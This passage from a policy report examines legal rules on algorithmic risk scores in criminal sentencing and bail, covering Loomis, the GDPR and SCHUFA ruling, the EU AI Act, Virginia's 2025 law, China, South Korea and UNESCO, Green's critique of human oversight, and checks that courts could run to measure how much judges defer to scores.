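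The same figures show that a judge learns little from the word "high". Of the 478 people in the sample who scored 7 or more, exactly half reoffended within two years. Horne heard that Loomis was high risk and described him as "extremely high risk". The Florida rate may not hold in Wisconsin, but a sixth caution giving the local rate would have been more informative to Horne than the other five.

### Loomis since 2016

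The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017, which left the decision in force without endorsing its reasoning. A review of the case law, *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025), says *Loomis* is "probably" still good law. It interprets the decision to mean that courts should consider COMPAS scores, but the Wisconsin court said only that they may. Lower courts in Indiana continue to cite the 2010 rulings. The legal database vLex lists *O'Connor v. State*, an appeal from April 2023, among the citing cases.

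*Loomis* binds only Wisconsin's courts, so judges elsewhere can receive a COMPAS score without any of the five cautions. Loomis himself did not bring an equal protection claim, so a Wisconsin defendant could still ask a court to decide on that ground whether a tool may rate a man as more dangerous than a woman with the same record.

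## Laws in Europe and elsewhere that require a human decision

Wisconsin's highest court allowed the use of a risk score at sentencing as long as the score did not determine the sentence. European Union law similarly distinguishes advice from decisions, but in legislation that applies far beyond the courts. The best-known example is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which took effect in 2018.

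### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorizes it with safeguards, or when the person has explicitly agreed to it.

The word "solely" makes the rule easy to get around. A bank could have a computer score every applicant and an employee sign every refusal without opening the file. European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this with guidance that human involvement must be more than "a token gesture" (quoted in Green, 2022, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*).

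The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a related loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A woman was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a negative report on her. When she asked how it had calculated her score, SCHUFA gave her the score and an outline of the method but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret, much as the makers of COMPAS did with Loomis. It also argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions.

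The CJEU disagreed, holding that the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. In a passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court observed that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". It reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, agencies and lenders could get around Article 22 by dividing the work between them. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the court read Article 22 as a prohibition, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

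Under this test, how much the decision depends on the score matters more than who signs the decision. Most of the American bail tools would probably pass. When the PSA recommended cash bail in Dane County, the judge who saw the recommendation imposed it only 52% of the time. New York is less clear because its judges almost always agreed with recommendations against simple release in violent felony cases. But they usually refused simple release in these cases even when the tool recommended it, so the high agreement doesn't show that they draw strongly on the score.

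### What applies in criminal courts

The Law Enforcement Directive, a 2016 companion to the GDPR, applies instead of the GDPR when public authorities, including criminal courts, process personal data to prosecute crimes or carry out sentences. Article 11 of the directive requires EU countries to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. A country may make exceptions by law if it provides safeguards, which must include the right to have a human intervene.

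That exception is wide, and it leaves more room for a binding rule than the directive's reputation suggests. On the directive's wording alone, a country could let a score decide who stays in jail before trial, as long as the defendant could then ask for a person to review the result. The European Convention on Human Rights would probably rule this out, because it entitles people arrested on suspicion of a crime to appear promptly before a judge.

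In SCHUFA, the court interpreted only the GDPR, so the judgment does not settle whether a score on which criminal judges draw strongly is also an automated decision under the directive. A defendant could argue that it is, because the directive uses nearly the same words.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for organizations that build and use AI systems. High-risk systems are legal but must meet stricter requirements. They include systems that help judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case, and tools that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending. The Act's definition of these authorities is broad enough to include bodies that carry out sentences.

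Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output and decide to disregard or reverse that output. Developers must also enable that person to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Organizations that use the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

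None of this requires evidence that the overseers catch mistakes. For systems that identify people from their faces at a distance, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for sentencing scores. Judges also don't have to explain why they followed or rejected the output, although a person harmed by a decision can ask what role the system played in it.

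The Act bans systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime. It does not ban systems that help people assess whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on verifiable facts linked to the crime.

It is unclear how far the EU AI Act's ban on predicting crime solely from profiling applies to sentencing. EU law defines profiling as the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, and a score calculated from age and criminal record seems to fit. But the Act also permits reoffending tools as high-risk systems when they don't rely solely on profiling, so the ban can't cover all of them. A judge who also considers facts from the hearing is relying on more than profiling, even if the tool uses nothing else.

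The simplest tools may fall outside the Act. An "AI system", by the Act's definition, has to infer how to produce its output, and the preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Researchers derived the PSA's points from data, but the software that courts use just adds them up, so lawyers could argue for or against counting it as an AI system.

The ban has applied since February 2025. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect that July postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as policing and justice. Until then, Article 14 places no obligations on courts or developers.

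### Virginia's shrinking requirement

Virginia, whose judges have had a sentencing score since 2002, passed a law on AI in criminal justice in 2025. The bill lost its strictest provisions before it became law. The first version below is Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1642* (2025), the second is the text the legislature originally passed, Virginia General Assembly's *HB 1642* (2025), and the last is the Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025).

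| Version | Limit on the tool | Reasons required |
|---|---|---|
| As introduced | No decision may rely solely on its recommendation without documented human oversight | Why the decision-maker accepted, changed or rejected the recommendation |
| As first passed | No decision may rest solely on its recommendation or prediction | None |
| As enacted | No decision without "the involvement of a human decision-maker" | None |

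The governor proposed the final wording, which the Virginia Division of Legislative Services describes as clarifying. That wording arguably weakened the rule, because a judge who signs whatever the tool recommends is involved in the decision even if it rests solely on the recommendation.

The enacted law also states that the judge or other responsible official must make the decision, and that a defendant may raise any objection existing law permits. It defines an AI tool as any algorithm that analyzes data and generates predictions or recommendations, which is broad enough to include the state's point-based sentencing tool. Judges could already decline that tool's recommendations without explanation, so the law changed little for them. It appears to rule out the automatic sentences that Stevenson and Doleac simulated, but a presumptive default would still be legal because the judge could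 depart from it.

### China, South Korea and UNESCO

In China, Article 5 of the Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) forbids AI to make a judicial decision in place of a judge, however far the technology advances. Under the Opinions, AI output is for reference only, and anyone using a court's AI system may decline its help or stop using it. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, China has no dedicated legislation on AI in criminal proceedings, so the Opinions serve as guidance. In March 2026, the court's president, Zhang Jun, said that AI must stay assistive and that only judges can bear responsibility for judgments (Caixin, *Two Sessions*, 2026).

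Article 10 of the same Opinions could weaken this freedom, because it encourages courts to develop AI that warns when a decision deviates from the usual standard, as part of managing the courts. A judge may ignore a recommended sentence of three years, but if giving one year sends a warning to a supervisor, three years becomes the safer choice. The warnings are also officially for reference only, but judges may still feel pressure to follow them, since a judge in the PSA pilot felt obliged to defer with even less reason to.

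South Korea is still planning how its courts will use AI. Its Supreme Court adopted a staged roadmap in December 2025, with tasks that include improving the sentencing system and assessing the risk of reoffending (Oh, 2026). The courts' advisory committee had recommended introducing AI into sentencing gradually, after checks for fairness and reliability, and only with final review by judges (MLex, *AI may be used to support trial sentencing, South Korea panel advises*, 2025).

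Lee Sook-yeon, the Supreme Court justice who leads the committee, told Seoul Shinmun (2026) that an AI judge would be unconstitutional because the constitution guarantees trial by a judge. She also cited the right to refuse fully automated decisions under Korean privacy law. Lee doubted that the courts could complete even a quarter of the roadmap's 20 tasks, because the courts needed 415 billion won over ten years and had secured 14.5 billion over four. The sentencing part has hardly begun. Choi (2026), a reporter for the news site iNews24, found that by the end of September the sentencing commission had spent none of its 6.6 billion won for an AI support system and had not chosen a contractor.

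Korean judges already have guidance on chatbots such as ChatGPT. Under the checklist described in Asia Business Daily's *AI Guidebook for Judges on Safe Use in Trials Released*, judges check whether they used the output only as reference material and made the final decision personally. A judge could honestly answer yes even if the output had changed the decision, since people often don't notice such influence. In The Korea Times' *AI expected to streamline dockets, reduce backlogs in Korean courts*, the law professor Lee Ho-sun warns that judges may check AI output carefully at first and then come to depend on it. The influence of risk tools faded over time in Virginia and Kentucky, but judges may find it harder to give up a chatbot that saves them hours of reading than a risk score.

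UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, launched guidelines for courts in December 2025. Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* reports that they contain 15 principles and emphasize human oversight and auditability (the ability to check afterward how a system was used). The guidelines are not binding. They address a lack of guidance. In a 2023 survey that UNESCO (2024) cites in its consultation draft, 44% of people working in justice systems used AI tools for their work, but only 9% said their organization had issued guidelines or provided training.

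| Rule | Could a score bind the judge? | Must the judge explain a departure? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law Enforcement Directive | Only if a law allows it, with safeguards | No | In force through national laws |
| AI Act | In effect no, because the overseer must be able to override | No | Oversight duties start in December 2027 |
| Virginia's statute | No | No | In force since July 2025 |
| China's Opinions | No | No | Guidance from the top court |
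| South Korea's roadmap | No, on the committee's advice | Not settled | A plan |
| UNESCO's guidelines | They advise human oversight | No duty | Advice |

A default like Kentucky's, which a judge could set aside in two words, would comply with every rule in the table. These laws address the rare case in which a score alone determines the decision, and they leave open how much legal force a recommendation may have when a person still decides.

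### Green's argument against relying on the human

Green argues that most people can't recognize bad recommendations, although rules of this kind assume that people with the power to reject them will usually notice them. Of the 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents he surveyed from around the world, 20 restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion and 7 require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

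Green argues that restricting solely automated decisions does little because courts and welfare agencies nearly always have a person involved already. Discretion would help if people used it well, but he concludes that they tend to follow an algorithm's wrong advice and reject its good advice. Under the documents on meaningful involvement, the overseer should understand the system and weigh all the other information. Green cites studies in which explanations led people to trust a system even when it was wrong, and others in which automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to check the system.

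Some of the guidance Green reviewed treats frequent agreement as a sign that the human approves recommendations without scrutiny. This gives officials a reason to disagree just to show independence. If a tool makes the right choice between two options in 90 of 100 cases and an official overrides ten recommendations at random, on average nine of those overrides reverse a right decision and one corrects a wrong one. The number of right decisions then falls from 90 to 82. Overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are correct. Green advises improving a tool that needs many overrides, or no longer using it.

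His second argument concerns blame. After police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose and sold the system were more responsible than those who used it. Under China's Opinions, accountability ultimately falls on the decision-maker, so a court that buys a bad system can likewise leave its judges to answer for the results.

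Green would place most of the responsibility on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to publish a written justification based on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. For decisions that need a lot of discretion, such as sentencing, the agency could use an algorithm only if it was trustworthy and research showed that it improved people's decisions. The agency would test this first on members of the public and then on practitioners, and keep monitoring after adoption. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan before anyone used the tool. Virginia would have trouble justifying its sentencing score under this standard, since researchers found no detectable improvement in public safety.

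### How strong the argument is

Much of Green's evidence comes from laboratory studies, by Green and Chen and by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, in which participants knew only a few facts about each case. Evidence from real decisions is more mixed. The judge in Dane County made fewer errors than the county's recommendations alone would have produced, and child welfare staff caught many mistaken scores. But Angelova and colleagues, in a study published after Green's article, found that most bail judges' overrides made decisions worse, which supports his argument.

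Green also treats judges' frequent overrides of release recommendations as harmful because they raise detention rates. That criticism is often fair for bail decisions, but a judge at sentencing may depart from a risk recommendation for reasons other than risk, as Virginia's judges seem to have done with young defendants.

Institutional review can't replace the judge's attention to the individual file, because a council that approves a tool can't know that a later score will include another person's convictions. Green does not propose removing the judge, and he accepts that better design might improve oversight, for example by having people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. But he gives little weight to what a judge does besides checking predictions, such as hearing the defendant and giving reasons that a higher court can review.

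Green's alternative also has an uncertain record. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission consulted the public for years and then held a vote, which is close to the democratic review he recommends. Judges ignored the notation that resulted. The commission might have learned this early if it had shown a draft form to a dozen judges. Pennsylvania's experience therefore supports Green's call for testing more than his confidence in public approval.

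The argument about blame is hard to answer where the law makes only the user responsible, but a law can hold several parties responsible. The AI Act requires a competent overseer and also places duties on developers and on the organizations that use their systems.

### Checks that an overseer of sentencing could run

None of these laws requires a court to measure how its judges respond to a score. A court administrator or sentencing commission could measure this in several ways, some of which researchers have already tried.

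The simplest measure is to record every override. A useful record would include the score as first calculated, any later change to the answers behind it, the recommendation and the sentence. Without the first two, the record would not show changes like those some pretrial officers in Virginia made. The overseer could then compare overrides by judge and by defendants' race, as Goh and colleagues did by race in New York. These records would show how often judges agreed with the recommendations, but not whether the recommendations influenced them.

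To measure the tool's influence, the overseer needs sentences that judges passed without it. The easiest approximation is Stevenson and Doleac's comparison of defendants just above and just below a cut-off, which uses ordinary court records but applies only to people near the cut-off. A stronger method is to withhold the score in randomly chosen cases, as the Wisconsin and Utah bail trials did. If about half of defendants go to prison, measuring a change in that rate with a margin of error of 3 percentage points takes about 2,100 sentences with the score and another 2,100 without it. A large state could collect that many in a year or two, but a small county would need longer.

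Opposite effects can cancel out in the overall rate, as they did in the experiment with a poorer and a wealthier defendant. The comparison should therefore be made separately for low and high scores and for different groups of defendants.

If judges recorded a provisional sentence before seeing the score, the overseer could also check in each case whether the sentence changed afterward, which a comparison of averages can't show. But the record would understate the score's influence if judges were reluctant to change what they had written.

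The most familiar safeguard is to require written reasons, usually only when a judge departs from the recommendation. This makes following the recommendation less work and less likely to draw criticism. Kentucky's default may have worked partly in this way. A legislature that wants judges to follow the tool may welcome this effect, but it makes the requirement poorly suited to guarding against automation bias.

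Virginia's original bill would have required a rationale for accepting a recommendation as well as for changing or rejecting it. Agreeing would then take as much paperwork as disagreeing. Judges who had to explain why they agreed might notice when a recommendation made no sense, or they might copy the same sentence into every file. None of the studies in this report has tested the requirement.

Finally, the overseer could recalculate a random sample of scores from the original records. This could catch mistakes like those in Maryland's worksheets even if no judge noticed them, and a defendant whose score was wrong could ask for a new hearing.

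| Check | What it can reveal | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Recording overrides | Where judges depart from recommendations, and for whom | Revealed disparities in New York bail cases; no evidence that recording improves decisions |
| Comparing cases on either side of a cut-off | Influence near the cut-off | Worked with Virginia's sentences |
| Withholding the score at random | Average influence | Worked in bail trials; untested at sentencing |
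| Provisional sentence before the score | Changes in individual cases | Small benefit in the laboratory; untested in court |
| Reasons for departures only | The judge's stated grounds | Kentucky suggests that it pushes judges toward the recommendation |
| Reasons for agreement and departure | The judge's stated grounds in every case | None |
| Recalculating a sample of scores | Mistakes in the score | Maryland's mistakes changed sentences; no test of the check itself |

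European data protection authorities are not allowed to supervise courts acting in their judicial role, so in the EU the judiciary itself would probably have to run the checks. If a judge's superiors see each override, the checks could put pressure on the judge, as China's deviation warnings might. Results for a whole court would avoid much of this pressure and be more reliable than results for individual judges.
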